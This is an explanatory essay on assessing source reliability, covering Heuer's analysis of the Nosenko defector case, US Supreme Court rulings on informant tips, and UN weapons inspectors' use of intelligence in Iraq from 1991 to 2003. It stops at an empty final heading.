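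## Testing a defector against known facts: the Nosenko dispute, 1962 to 1987

Yuri Nosenko worked in the part of the KGB, the Soviet security service, that watched foreigners inside the Soviet Union. In June 1962, while in Geneva with a disarmament delegation, he offered information to the CIA. According to *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), he said he needed about $250 to replace stolen money. In January 1964 he returned to Geneva and asked to defect. He said he had been in charge of the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had killed President Kennedy two months earlier, and that the KGB had played no part in the murder.

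By then several CIA officers thought the KGB had sent Nosenko. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected in December 1961, had predicted that Moscow would send somebody to discredit him. James Angleton, the head of the CIA's counterintelligence staff, and Tennent Bagley, who had met Nosenko in Geneva, came to believe that Nosenko was that man and that his task was to protect a Soviet mole high in the CIA. The agency confined Nosenko in April 1964 and held him in isolation for more than three years, but he never confessed to being a plant. In 1967 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, gave the case to the Office of Security. Bruce Solie of that office questioned Nosenko again, this time in a friendly way, and concluded in October 1968 that he was a genuine defector. The CIA freed him and made him a paid consultant.

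The CIA eventually produced six major studies of the case, which reached opposite verdicts. Richards Heuer, a former operations officer who had followed the dispute without handling Nosenko, compared them in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987), published in the agency's internal journal. He concluded that his colleagues disagreed partly because they applied five different tests, which he called motive, anomalies and inconsistencies, the litmus test, cost accounting, and the predictive test. In the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, his colleague James Bruce traces Heuer's later method of competing hypotheses to this puzzle.

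### Motive

An officer who starts from motive asks whether the adversary had a reason, an opportunity and the means to deceive. In 1962, officers had serious reasons for suspicion. Kim Philby, a KGB agent since 1933, had once run British counterintelligence against the Soviet Union, and Heinz Felfe had held the equivalent post in West Germany until his arrest in 1961. The Polish defector whose information exposed Felfe also reported that the KGB had an agent in the CIA's Soviet operations.

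The Soviets had arrested Pyotr Popov, a valuable CIA source, in 1959, and a mole might have betrayed him. Nosenko offered a more reassuring explanation that involved no mole. He said a maid had treated an American diplomat's clothes with a powder that set off a sensor in the Soviet postal system, which led the KGB to the diplomat's secret letters. Officers who already believed there was a mole thought this was a cover story.

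Motive, opportunity and means show only what an adversary could have done. Heuer points out that most people could cheat on their taxes and would gain by it, yet don't. The reasoning about Nosenko was also circular, because the existence of a mole would have given the KGB a reason to send him, and his supposed dishonesty was then taken as evidence of the mole.

Golitsyn had already reported about ten of the KGB operations that Nosenko described in 1962, so the overlap looked like an attempt to mislead investigators. But in three of the most important of these cases, Nosenko's fuller account allowed Western services to act. Few people had a chance to challenge this argument about his motive at the time, because the formal assessments left it out and relied on faults in his story.

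### Anomalies and inconsistencies

Nosenko's account had many faults, and Bagley's February 1967 report on them ran to 835 pages. Nosenko had given three different dates for joining the KGB and had lied about his rank. He claimed to have been deputy head of the section working against the American embassy in 1960 and 1961, but he had never heard of some of the section's operations.

Checking a story for contradictions can expose a lie, but the lie may have nothing to do with hostile control. Nosenko was the spoiled son of a Soviet minister. He had failed an examination in Marxism-Leninism, got into the KGB through a family friend and kept his job through his mother's connections. He lied to hide this and to seem more important. The Russian word for his post, *zamestitel*, was also closer to "assistant" than to the American idea of a deputy who knows everything his chief knows.

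The CIA created other contradictions itself. In 1962 Nosenko told it about an American sergeant who repaired code machines. The faulty record called the man a mechanic, which readers took to mean a garage mechanic. When Nosenko corrected the mistake in 1964, the CIA criticised him for changing his story. Nobody made a faithful Russian transcript of the 1962 tapes until 1965.

Most of the anomalies were about as likely to come from a frightened, boastful but genuine defector as from a plant, so even hundreds of them proved little. Three officers from Bagley's old division reviewed the case and found only 14 anomalies that any of the three considered important. They voted two to one in Nosenko's favour in January 1969.

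Nosenko's account of Oswald remains hard to believe. He said the KGB had never questioned Oswald, a former US Marine radar operator, about his military service. John Hart, who investigated the case for the CIA in 1976 and defended Nosenko before Congress in 1978, called this part of his reporting "incredible" and suggested ignoring it.

### The litmus test

The litmus test compares a source with another source or a fact that the service is certain of. The results are strong if that certainty is justified. In this case, officers were certain that Nosenko was a plant, so they distrusted anyone who supported him. About a dozen sources came under suspicion.

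Yuri Loginov, whom the KGB had trained to live abroad under a false identity, volunteered to the CIA in 1961. Nosenko had described a hunt for Alexandr Cherepanov, a former KGB officer who had passed secret documents to the American embassy. Loginov reported that he had seen the KGB search Cherepanov's country house, which was next to Loginov's father's. Because this supported Nosenko's account, the CIA took it as proof that Loginov was part of the suspected KGB plot, and arranged for South Africa to arrest him. In July 1969 he went back to the Soviets in a prisoner exchange, after resisting for four hours at the crossing point. Heuer believed that Loginov was genuine and reported that the KGB may have executed him. Bagley later said that critics had "badly misreported" the case.

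Officers also applied the test inconsistently. They trusted Golitsyn, who confirmed that Nosenko had been a KGB officer, yet Bagley concluded in his first report that Nosenko probably had not been one.

### Cost accounting

Solie's main test was whether the KGB would willingly have given away what Nosenko supplied. Nosenko provided names or leads for some 238 Americans and 200 other foreigners in whom the KGB had taken an interest. Golitsyn had reported only that the American embassy in Moscow was bugged, but Nosenko described where the microphones were in particular offices. The State Department tore out the walls and found 52 microphones, 47 of them still active.

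Heuer held that this approach can be used only to argue that there is no deception. Supplying a secret that seriously hurts the other side is a reason to believe a source, but failing to supply one is not much of a reason to disbelieve him, because many honest people have little access. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of genuine sources and 3% of controlled ones ever supply such a secret. If the odds start even, a source who supplies one is about 91% likely to be genuine. A source who supplies none is still about 42% likely to be genuine, because 70% of genuine sources also supply none. Strictly speaking, the lack of such a secret is slight evidence of control, but it is far too weak to settle a case.

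CIA officers made this mistake in March 1964. They argued that Nosenko's "positive intelligence" (information other than counterintelligence) was so meagre that it cast doubt on him "without reference to other criteria". In a now-declassified memorandum, another officer replied that this was incorrect, and that nobody had consulted the three people in the Clandestine Service qualified to judge.

Nosenko's accusers also discounted his reports of KGB operations that another defector had already revealed, and doubted the rest because nobody could confirm them. The first objection was reasonable, since the KGB would have lost little by having Nosenko repeat what Golitsyn had told the CIA. But together the two objections left Nosenko almost no way to establish his credibility.

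Cost accounting is difficult because it requires knowing how much the adversary would sacrifice. As the apparent Soviet sacrifices grew, some believers decided that the mole must be even more important than they had thought, while others lost faith in the theory. One former counterintelligence chief in the Soviet division began to doubt it when he learned that an East European officer had been supplying important Warsaw Pact military documents for years. Heuer thought cost accounting had given the right answer about Nosenko, but he warned that it could fail when the stakes were so high that an adversary would sacrifice almost anything.

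### The predictive test

In a predictive test, officers state beforehand what should happen if a source is controlled, then check whether it does. Nobody did this explicitly with Nosenko, but the theory that he was a KGB plant implied that he would break under interrogation, that investigators would find the mole, and that his leads would point to agents the KGB could afford to lose. He did not break, and a long search found no high-level mole. Some of his leads were worthless, but a significant number exposed valuable agents. The loss of those agents is the strongest evidence against the theory, because a well-trained plant might have resisted interrogation and a careful mole might have escaped the search.

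A prediction is useful only if the rival explanation implies something different. Nosenko's appearance six months after Golitsyn's defection seemed to confirm Golitsyn's prediction that the KGB would send someone, but a genuine volunteer might have appeared at the same time. Golitsyn had also predicted that the newcomer would try to discredit him, but Nosenko never criticized him.

The test works only while a case is still developing, because otherwise there is nothing left to predict. Officers must also say in advance what would prove them wrong, which Heuer thought most would find uncomfortable.

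### Questions with known answers

In ordinary debriefings, officers use simpler versions of these tests. They ask questions they already know the answers to, check whether the source's job would have given him the access he claims, and note predictions they can check later. In the summer of 1965, for example, the CIA had Deryabin, an earlier defector, question Nosenko about how he had joined the KGB. Deryabin had been a KGB personnel officer in Moscow when Nosenko claimed to have joined.

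A question with a known answer loses its value if the other side knows the service has the answer. Suppose someone who genuinely held a post would have an 80% chance of knowing a particular fact, and an unprepared impostor a 10% chance. If the other side realises the service can check this fact, it will teach the fact to its impostor, whose chance of knowing it might rise to 95%. The table uses these invented figures and starts from even odds.

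| Situation | Probability that the source is genuine after a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The other side does not know the service has the answer | 89% | 18% |
| The other side knows, and has prepared its man | 46% | 80% |

A wrong answer can be evidence that a source is genuine, because a well-prepared impostor would have been taught the right one. Heuer made this argument about the gaps in Nosenko's knowledge of the embassy operations. If the KGB had wanted the CIA to think Nosenko knew about all of them, it would have worked out which ones the CIA already knew about and taught him those. Officers who believed in a high-level mole should have found this especially persuasive, because the mole could have told the KGB what the CIA could check. But a cleverer adversary could leave a few gaps on purpose, and then neither right nor wrong answers would reveal much.

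The other side can make a good guess at what the service knows even without a mole. According to Golitsyn, the KGB's disinformation department would review what each Soviet intelligence defector had given away. A debriefer's questions may also reveal what his service knows.

Checks on access fail if the other side sends someone who really held the job. They can also wrongly discredit an honest man if the service misunderstands his organisation. Before Nosenko arrived, the CIA knew very little about his part of the KGB, and his interrogators wrote their own description of what a deputy head should know. Checking a source's predictions fails when the adversary controls the event or, as with Garbo's convoy letter, makes sure an accurate warning arrives too late.

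The embassy microphones were a better test because the CIA did not know where they were and could find out only by opening the walls. Nosenko turned out to be right, and the KGB lost 47 working microphones.

### The cost of suspicion

Critics called the theory the "Monster Plot". Hart's 1976 study, the CIA's own review of the affair, describes how it "shattered the whole basis for confirmation". If every Soviet source might be part of one deception, the CIA could not assume that any two of them were independent. In 1964 Nosenko suggested that the CIA recruit two of his friends, Soviet diplomats in New York and Paris. The agency had independent evidence that both might be open to an approach, but Bagley's division took the evidence about the man in New York as a sign that the KGB was offering him to the CIA.

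Hart did not have time to search the files for every lost opportunity. His answer to how many more agents and defectors the CIA might have gained was "Nobody knows." The loss could have mattered, because nearly all of the agency's sources of strategic intelligence in the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. He also found that the directorate had no written criteria for judging a defector's bona fides, so the result depended on who was in charge.

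The search for the mole damaged the careers of several innocent officers. Golitsyn picked Peter Karlow from a list of Slavic names. The FBI investigated Karlow and concluded in 1963 that he was not the man Golitsyn had described, but the CIA pressed him to resign, reportedly at Angleton's urging. Royden writes that Congress later passed a special act to compensate Karlow.

Bagley never accepted that Nosenko was genuine. *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014) includes a talk he gave by telephone to a 2012 conference. He called the claim that suspicion had paralysed the CIA's Soviet operations "pure invention" and said the agency had turned away no defectors in Angleton's time. He also said that at least two moles had been in the agency during those years. He thought the real damage came later, when officers ridiculed suspicion as "sick-think" and gave sources the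 benefit of the doubt. He blamed this trust for the CIA's acceptance of the Cuban double agents. He also said officers neglected counterintelligence until the mid-1980s, when the Soviets arrested the agency's sources in their intelligence services.

Bagley was defending his own record, and his division's suspicion of Nosenko's friends counts against him, but "paralysed" seems too strong. The CIA occasionally tried to pursue both friends. It also kept running Dimitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer whom Angleton considered a double agent and who became one of its most productive sources. Heuer, who had believed in the plot in 1965, thought it would have been irresponsible not to consider it. He blamed his colleagues for failing to notice the evidence accumulating against it, and thought the division should have assigned someone to argue that Nosenko was innocent.

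The political scientist H. Bradford Westerfield reprinted Heuer's article in 1995, the year after Aldrich Ames's arrest. His introduction linked the clearing of Nosenko to "years of reluctance to suspect even Aldrich Ames". This is plausible, because officers who remembered what had happened to Karlow might have hesitated to accuse a colleague. But Angleton had left the CIA more than ten years before Ames began spying, and his own search had missed the moles that Bagley said were there. When Heuer wrote in 1987 that concern about high-level penetration of the CIA's Soviet operations had eased with time, he was discussing the fears of the 1960s, but Ames had already been working for Moscow for two years.

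## How courts decide whether a tip justifies a search, 1959 to the present

CIA officers argued for decades about whether Nosenko was genuine. A judge reviewing an informant's tip has to decide only whether it gives the police enough reason to stop someone, arrest him or search his home. The judge considers only what the police knew before they acted, so the decision doesn't depend on whether the tip turns out to be true.

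In the United States, the rules come from the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause". More intrusive actions require stronger evidence, an arrangement that an AI inspectorate could copy. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, and probable cause, a higher standard, to arrest him or search his home. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a judge later finds that the police acted on too little evidence, prosecutors usually can't use what the police found.

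### Confirming everything except the crime

In September 1956 a paid informant named Hereford told Marsh, a federal narcotics agent in Denver, that James Draper had gone to Chicago by train to fetch three ounces of heroin and would return by train on the morning of the 8th or the 9th. Hereford described Draper's build, clothes and tan zipper bag, and said he usually walked fast. Hereford had been an informant for about six months, and Marsh had always found him accurate.

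Nobody matching the description arrived on the 8th. On the 9th a man whose clothes, bag and walk matched it got off a train from Chicago. Marsh arrested him without a warrant and found a syringe and 865 grains of heroin, about two ounces. Hereford died four days later, so he never testified about how he knew.

In *Draper v. United States* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arrest. The majority reasoned that once Marsh had confirmed every other part of the tip, he had reasonable grounds to believe the part about the heroin. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, writing that the officers did not know why Hereford thought Draper was carrying drugs and had not tried to find out. He argued that if Hereford's word was enough to make this arrest legal, it would also have protected the police if they had jailed an innocent man.

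The checks at the station showed that Hereford knew a lot about Draper's journey, but a friend with a grudge might have known as much. Hereford's good record made a tip out of spite less likely. The majority relied on both the record and the details, so the ruling left unclear how much the details would have proved alone.

### Two separate requirements

In January 1960 two Houston police officers applied for a warrant to search the home of a man named Aguilar. They swore that they had "received reliable information from a credible person" that he kept heroin and other drugs there, and gave no further details about the informant. When they arrived with the warrant, they heard a commotion inside and caught Aguilar trying to get rid of a packet of narcotics. A Texas court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

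In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a conviction even though the informant's tip was right. The majority held that whoever issues a warrant based on a tip must learn some of the circumstances that led the informant to his conclusion and some of the officer's reasons for believing him. Lawyers call these the informant's basis of knowledge and his veracity, and they correspond roughly to access and honesty in an intelligence service's assessment of a source.

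The majority noted that, without this rule, a police officer with only a hunch could mention it to a colleague, who could then swear that he had heard it from a credible person, even though there was still no evidence for the hunch.

For contrast, the majority cited an affidavit (a sworn written statement) that a Washington detective had used in 1957. His informant reported buying drugs in a particular apartment many times, most recently the day before the detective signed the statement. The informant said the sellers kept the drugs on themselves, under a pillow, on a dresser or on a window ledge. The detective added that the informant had been right before and that other sources had told him the same thing.

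In *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled a warrant invalid even though the FBI had supplied more information than the Houston officers. Agents had followed William Spinelli on five days in August 1965, repeatedly seen him drive from Illinois into St. Louis, and once watched him enter an apartment that had two telephones. A "confidential reliable informant" had told them that he was using those two numbers to take bets. But the FBI had given no reason for calling the informant reliable, and the informant had not claimed to have seen Spinelli taking bets or to have placed one with him.

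The majority accepted that a very detailed tip might make up for the lack of an explanation of how the informant knew. A magistrate, the official who issues warrants, could reasonably infer from Hereford's description of Draper that Hereford had a good source. The informant in Spinelli's case had offered only two telephone numbers and an accusation, which he could have picked up from a chance remark in a bar.

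Justice Byron White agreed with the result but doubted whether confirming nine facts could establish a tenth. If an informant says there is gambling equipment in apartment 607 and then describes apartment 201 correctly, White wrote, his knowledge of 201 hardly makes him more believable about 607. If he says there are drugs in a locked safe, and the building's manager confirms everything about the apartment except what is in the safe, White thought the claim about the drugs was not much more believable, because the informant might have heard about the safe from somebody else or guessed what was in it.

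White thought the telephones were better evidence than that. A man who visits an apartment other than his own home, with two telephone lines, is probably using it for business, and bookmakers need several lines. The detail the agents had confirmed therefore made gambling itself more likely, whereas Draper's raincoat and brown slacks would have been just as common among innocent passengers.

### The anonymous letter about Lance and Sue Gates

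On 3 May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, a suburb of Chicago, received an anonymous handwritten letter about a married couple, Lance and Sue Gates. The writer said the couple made their living selling drugs and had more than $100,000 worth in their basement. According to the letter, Sue would drive to Florida that day, leave the car to be loaded with drugs, and fly back. Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car home.

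A detective named Mader found that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Federal agents watched Lance arrive, take a taxi to a motel and go to a room registered to Susan Gates. At seven the next morning he and a woman drove north in a car with Illinois plates. Mader gave these facts and the letter to a judge, who issued a warrant for the house and car. When the couple reached home, the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk and more in the house.

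Three Illinois courts ruled the evidence inadmissible. Nobody knew who had written the letter, whether the writer was honest, or how he or she had learned about the drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), agreed that the letter was insufficient by itself, but reversed because of what Mader had confirmed. The Court abandoned the two-part test and told magistrates to decide, from all the circumstances together, whether there was a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime. It doubted that putting a number on that probability would help.

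The majority had practical reasons for the change. Police can seldom establish that someone is honest if they can't identify him, so a strict two-part test would make anonymous tips nearly useless. Many of the people who issue warrants are not lawyers. Some courts had also applied the test absurdly. In one Texas case, a robbery suspect confessed, handed over $800 of the stolen money and told police that the gun was in his accomplice's apartment. The court threw out the warrant because the officer's statement did not adequately explain how the suspect knew where the gun was.

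Under the new approach, strong evidence that an informant was honest could compensate for weak evidence of how he knew, and the reverse. This works only up to a point, because an informant who never lies but repeats rumours that are true one time in five will be right only one time in five. The majority's example was more persuasive because its informant had an unusually good record of predicting crimes in his area. Someone with that record is probably well informed as well as honest.

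Justice William Brennan objected that the court had long refused to accept a police officer's unexplained belief, even under oath, and had no reason to be more generous to an anonymous stranger. Justice John Paul Stevens focused on a mistake in the letter, which said Sue would fly home. She was in fact in Florida with her husband, and they drove north together.

Stevens thought this mattered because the writer had described a plan in which one of the two was always in Bloomingdale, which suggested they were guarding something in the basement. The real journey looked much more like a holiday, and the highway they took also led to Disney World. It was suspicious that the couple drove home for 22 hours without a proper stop, but the judge could not have known this when he signed the warrant. Stevens suspected that the majority had been influenced by knowing that the police found marijuana.

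The majority replied that informants need not be infallible. It gave particular weight to the writer's knowledge of the couple's future actions, which a stranger would have had trouble predicting. It conceded that a talkative neighbour or travel agent might have known their plans.

White, who agreed with the outcome for different reasons, pointed out that Illinois could keep the two-part test under its own constitution. The ruling set the minimum that the federal Constitution requires of the police, and states remained free to adopt stricter rules.

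### Anonymous callers

In April 1987 an anonymous caller told police in Montgomery, Alabama, that Vanessa White would leave an apartment at a particular time. The caller said she would drive a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight to Dobey's Motel, carrying about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers went to the building, stopped her car, searched it with her consent and found drugs. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the tip and the officers' checks together gave them reasonable suspicion for the stop.

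The police in Miami had less information in October 1995, when an anonymous caller said that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Two officers found a person matching the description and frisked him. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the call did not justify the frisk, because it included no prediction that the officers could use to test the caller's knowledge.

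Florida and the federal government argued that the tip was reliable because the description was accurate. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a tip must be reliable "in its assertion of illegality", not only in identifying a person. Anyone passing the bus stop could have described the shirt. When the officers found the man wearing it, they learned whom the caller meant, but nothing about whether he had a gun.

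Suppose police receive 100 letters like the one about the Gateses. In 30 cases the writer knows about a real drug run. In 20 an acquaintance knows the couple's travel plans and has made up the drugs. In the other 50 the writer has invented everything. If the first two groups describe the journey correctly 90% of the time and the third group 2% of the time, police will confirm the journey in 27, 18 and 1 cases respectively. Confirming the journey therefore raises the chance that there are drugs from 30% to about 59% (27 of 46).

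The check has eliminated nearly all the writers who knew nothing. But further checks on the itinerary can't distinguish the 30 honest writers from the 20 malicious acquaintances, so they can never raise the probability above 60%. To raise it further, the police would need to confirm something connected with the drugs. For the caller at the bus stop, the probability stays at 30% even after the first check, because honest callers and liars can describe a shirt equally well.

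The U.S. Supreme Court also refused to make an exception for tips about illegal guns. It left open whether a report of a greater danger, such as a person carrying a bomb, might justify a search without any showing that the tip was reliable. The standard would then depend on both how intrusive the search was and the harm that could follow if the police did nothing.

The justices split five to four over another anonymous call in *Navarette v. California* (2014). According to WGBH's *Supreme Court Gives Police New Power to Rely on Anonymous Tips* (2014), a woman called 911, the American emergency number, in August 2008 and said that a pickup truck had run her off the road. She gave its make, model, licence plate and location. Police stopped a matching truck, smelled marijuana as they walked up to it, and found 30 pounds of it inside.

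Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that the caller was necessarily claiming to be an eyewitness, which gave her a basis of knowledge (quoted in Simple Justice's *A Simple Rule, Slip-Slided Away*, 2014). According to FindLaw, he also argued that she was more credible because the authorities can trace 911 calls and punish people who make false ones. The risk of being traced and punished should reduce false reports, but only among callers who know about it.

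Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that the police had followed the truck for five minutes and seen no bad driving. Courthouse News reported his view that a driver drunk enough to swerve once could be expected to swerve again soon. In effect, the police had made a prediction from the tip, and it had failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drunk driver has a 60% chance of visibly driving badly within five minutes and a sober one has a 5% chance. Five minutes without bad driving would then reduce a 50% suspicion of drunkenness to about 30%. The effect would be smaller if the driver had noticed the police and driven more carefully.

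Rulings like these are a poor guide to how often informants are right. Douglas remarked in his *Draper* dissent that the people who ask courts for protection from searches are usually criminals. If the police search someone and find nothing, that person has no evidence to exclude and is less likely to appear in such a case. A useful hit rate would include searches in which the police found nothing, and compare what they found in the others with what the informant alleged. The marijuana in Navarette's truck would not count as a hit, since the caller had complained about his driving.

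### An accurate record of what a source said

Judges who never meet an informant also depend on whoever wrote down his words. This problem arose in the case of Adnan Latif, a Yemeni held by the United States at Guantánamo Bay. Latif denied having been part of the Taliban and said he had travelled to Pakistan and Afghanistan in 2001 for treatment of head injuries from a car accident. The government relied mainly on an intelligence report, and Latif disputed its accuracy. A district judge refused to presume that the report was accurate and ruled in his favour.

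In *Latif, et al. v. Obama, et al.* (2011), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that ruling aside and sent the case back. It held that judges should presume that an official identified the source correctly and summarised his words faithfully, unless there was clear evidence otherwise. They should not presume that the source told the truth, because an official can accurately record a lie or a coerced statement.

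Brookings' *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0* (2016) makes the same distinction between two meanings of "accuracy". Some earlier judges had refused to presume that the government's evidence was accurate because they thought they would then have to accept disputed statements as true, including some that prisoners said interrogators had obtained by torture.

The distinction protects a prisoner less when the record is of his own alleged admission, because a judge who accepts that he said it may see little reason to doubt it unless there is evidence of coercion. Much therefore depends on whether the presumption about the record is justified. Judge David Tatel, dissenting, thought the presumption suited documents from open and familiar procedures, and that judges knew too little about how officials produced intelligence reports. Latif's lawyers stressed the chaotic conditions, the use of interpreters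 and the risk of transcription errors.

The majority replied that courts made the same presumption about documents such as foreign tax receipts without knowing how officials had prepared them. It added that the government had the strongest incentive to record intelligence accurately, because it was trying to prevent an attack. That incentive is a good reason to doubt that officials deliberately falsified records, but it does little to rule out honest mistakes, such as those in the CIA's record of what Nosenko said in 1962.

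## UN inspectors acting on intelligence tips in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to let United Nations weapons inspectors into any site they chose, without notice. They could test even a weak tip by going to look, without the probable cause that police in the United States need to search a home. But they had few secret sources of their own, so most tips came from governments, some of which had other uses for what the inspectors saw.

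In Resolution 687, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the chemical, biological and missile declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which normally checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, sent a separate team to check the nuclear declarations.

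UNSCOM's *United Nations Special Commission* lists the inspectors' rights, including free movement and the copying of records. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British public inquiry into the 2003 war, that inspectors could also ask to see anybody, check Iraq's statements with exporters, and receive intelligence from governments.

### Programmes that Iraq denied

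Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, several national intelligence agencies gave IAEA inspectors evidence that led them to one. The first inspections in 1991 revealed that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, which can make it usable in a bomb. The United Nations' *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* acknowledges that the IAEA's routine inspections had missed this. At the time, its inspectors could not visit places that a state had not declared. The agency later strengthened its rules and began to use satellite images, patterns of purchases and intelligence.

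Blix thought nuclear programmes were the easiest to uncover, because an inspector who finds one stage of production can ask where the next one is. He thought biological programmes were probably the hardest. For four years Iraq denied having had one. UNSCOM's inspectors were suspicious, for example when they walked into freshly painted buildings, but did not catch the Iraqis red-handed.

The inspectors relied on a "material balance". They took the amount of a weapon or material that Iraq had made or imported, subtracted what it had used in its war with Iran and what it had destroyed, and asked where the rest was. They could check the first figure against records from exporting countries, without relying on Iraq. The Washington Institute reported that many governments were reluctant to hand over such embarrassing information until UNSCOM had proved it could keep it confidential. Rolf Ekeus,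 UNSCOM's first chairman, said in a Carnegie Endowment report that governments insisted on secrecy even from their allies. According to the same report, UNSCOM discovered covert dealings between Iraq and more than 500 companies between 1993 and 1998.

A gap in the balance could mean that Iraq was hiding something, or only that it had lost the paperwork. Like most of his colleagues, Blix had believed that the Iraqis were very good bookkeepers, so he became suspicious when the figures did not tally. He later conceded that their records from the end of the Gulf War were poor because they had buried things in a hurry. The inspectors had underestimated how likely a gap was even if Iraq had nothing left, so they treated it as stronger evidence than it was.

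Even so, their suspicion was often right. In 1991 Iraq declared that it had done only laboratory research on VX, a nerve agent. By 1995 UNSCOM had found evidence of a much larger effort, and in 1996 Iraq admitted to producing 3.9 tonnes, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005).

### UNSCOM's information unit

More than 30 governments gave UNSCOM intelligence, but fewer than five did so regularly. UNSCOM set up an information assessment unit to handle it, headed first by a Canadian and then by a Briton. Both had worked in military intelligence in their own countries. Ekeus considered this essential because the main suppliers would not have trusted them otherwise.

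The unit belonged to a small organisation. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by the commission that replaced UNSCOM, found that the same headquarters staff had prepared inspections and assessed the results. They knew the sites at first hand but had little time to absorb outside information. UNSCOM also had only two photo interpreters for the images that American U-2 aircraft took on its behalf, so Israeli interpreters helped under an arrangement with the US government. Israel had a strong interest in the result, but UNSCOM's two interpreters could hardly recheck much of the Israelis' work.

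National governments also lent UNSCOM nearly all of its staff and paid their salaries. Many countries sent their best experts in the early years, but the review concluded that staff on loan would inevitably appear loyal first to their own governments.

### Hussein Kamel

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's cousin and son-in-law, had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. On 22 August Ekeus questioned him in Amman for about three hours, together with Zifferero of the IAEA and Smidovich of UNSCOM. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records the meeting.

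Kamel had better access than almost any other source. He told the inspectors that Iraq's biological programme had concentrated on anthrax and had filled bombs and a few missile warheads. He named Rashdiyah as the main site for developing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and confirmed that Iraq had concealed it. He also said that he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons, and that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and missiles too. He said Iraq had kept blueprints, missile moulds, and two Russian launchers that an elite guard unit was hiding.

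Parts of the interview were poor tests of what Kamel knew, because the questions already contained the facts that the inspectors wanted him to confirm. Ekeus told him that UNSCOM knew Iraq had put biological agents into bombs in December 1990, and Kamel agreed. When Kamel said there had been very few missile warheads, Ekeus suggested 25, and Kamel agreed.

Zifferero handled a suspicious document better. It was supposedly a letter to Kamel from a member of a special committee, and the IAEA had received its first page by fax in April 1995. Zifferero showed it to Kamel without giving an opinion. Kamel called it false before Zifferero told him that the IAEA had reached the same conclusion, so his verdict was independent of the agency's. He then pointed out mistakes in the opening phrase and the data in the top corner. However, he plainly disliked the scientist connected with the letter, whom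 he called a professional liar.

The claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons was much harder to check. Smidovich objected that UNSCOM could find no traces of the biological weapons' destruction. Kamel first said they had been destroyed after the inspectors' visits, then said it had happened before the inspectors came. An officer using the cost-accounting test from the Nosenko case would have given more weight to Kamel's details of the secret programmes, which harmed the Iraqi government, than to his statement that nothing remained, which that government wanted the inspectors to believe.

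This second half was essentially true. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that Saddam had ordered the weapons destroyed in 1991, and that the Iraqis had done much of the work without inviting the inspectors, so they could not prove it. Physical evidence emerged only in February 2003, when Iraq dug up two complete bombs and what it said were the remains of 118 more at a site where it had declared destroying bombs filled with biological agents. Blix recalled that experts pieced the fragments together and found the Iraqi account fairly correct.

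Kamel's departure also gave the inspectors evidence that did not depend on his honesty. It shook the Iraqi leadership, which cooperated for several months and surrendered important documents, according to the Washington Institute. Ekeus already expected to study papers from a farm linked to Kamel when the two met in Amman. The Iraqis had to assume that Kamel would reveal what he knew, so they had less reason to keep hiding it.

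Kamel seems not to have been truthful about everything. When Fischer interviewed him for *Time* magazine the following month (*Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*), Kamel denied having met CIA officers, but the magazine's sources said that he had.

### The spying allegations

Iraq had often moved equipment to hide it from inspectors. *Disarming Iraq*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes satellite intelligence showing officials taking forbidden items out of the back of a building while inspectors came in at the front. From 1996 UNSCOM therefore used listening equipment inside Iraq, which required it to cooperate closely with the governments that supported it.

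Ekeus later acknowledged that supporting governments were tempted to use this system for their own purposes. He wrote that some "clumsy efforts" to do so harmed UNSCOM's credibility and yielded nothing of value to whoever was responsible, but he did not name the country. At a forum that Moghadam summarised for the Washington Institute, a speaker said that the United States had "perverted the UNSCOM process", but also argued that Iraqi obstruction had forced UNSCOM to make extraordinary efforts to get information.

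Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that some inspectors had come from intelligence services and performed "a sort of dual function", though he did not know how often. UNSCOM's large teams flew in through an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed and debriefed. Press reports exposing the connection discredited the whole of UNSCOM. Its inspections had already ended in late 1998, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

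Inspectors had often treated a refusal to let them in as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the allegations also weakened that evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state with hidden weapons would block an inspection of a sensitive site 80% of the time and a state without them would do so 10% of the time. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 8. But a state that expects the inspectors to pass on what they see has another reason to refuse. If this raises the rate for a state without hidden weapons to 40%, the ratio falls to 2.

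Blix said in 2004 that Saddam worried inspectors would tell foreign services where his conventional weapons were, making the weapons easy targets (Powell 2004, *Seeking the Truth*). Iraq had grounds for this fear, as the United States and Britain had bombed the country in December 1998.

### One-way traffic

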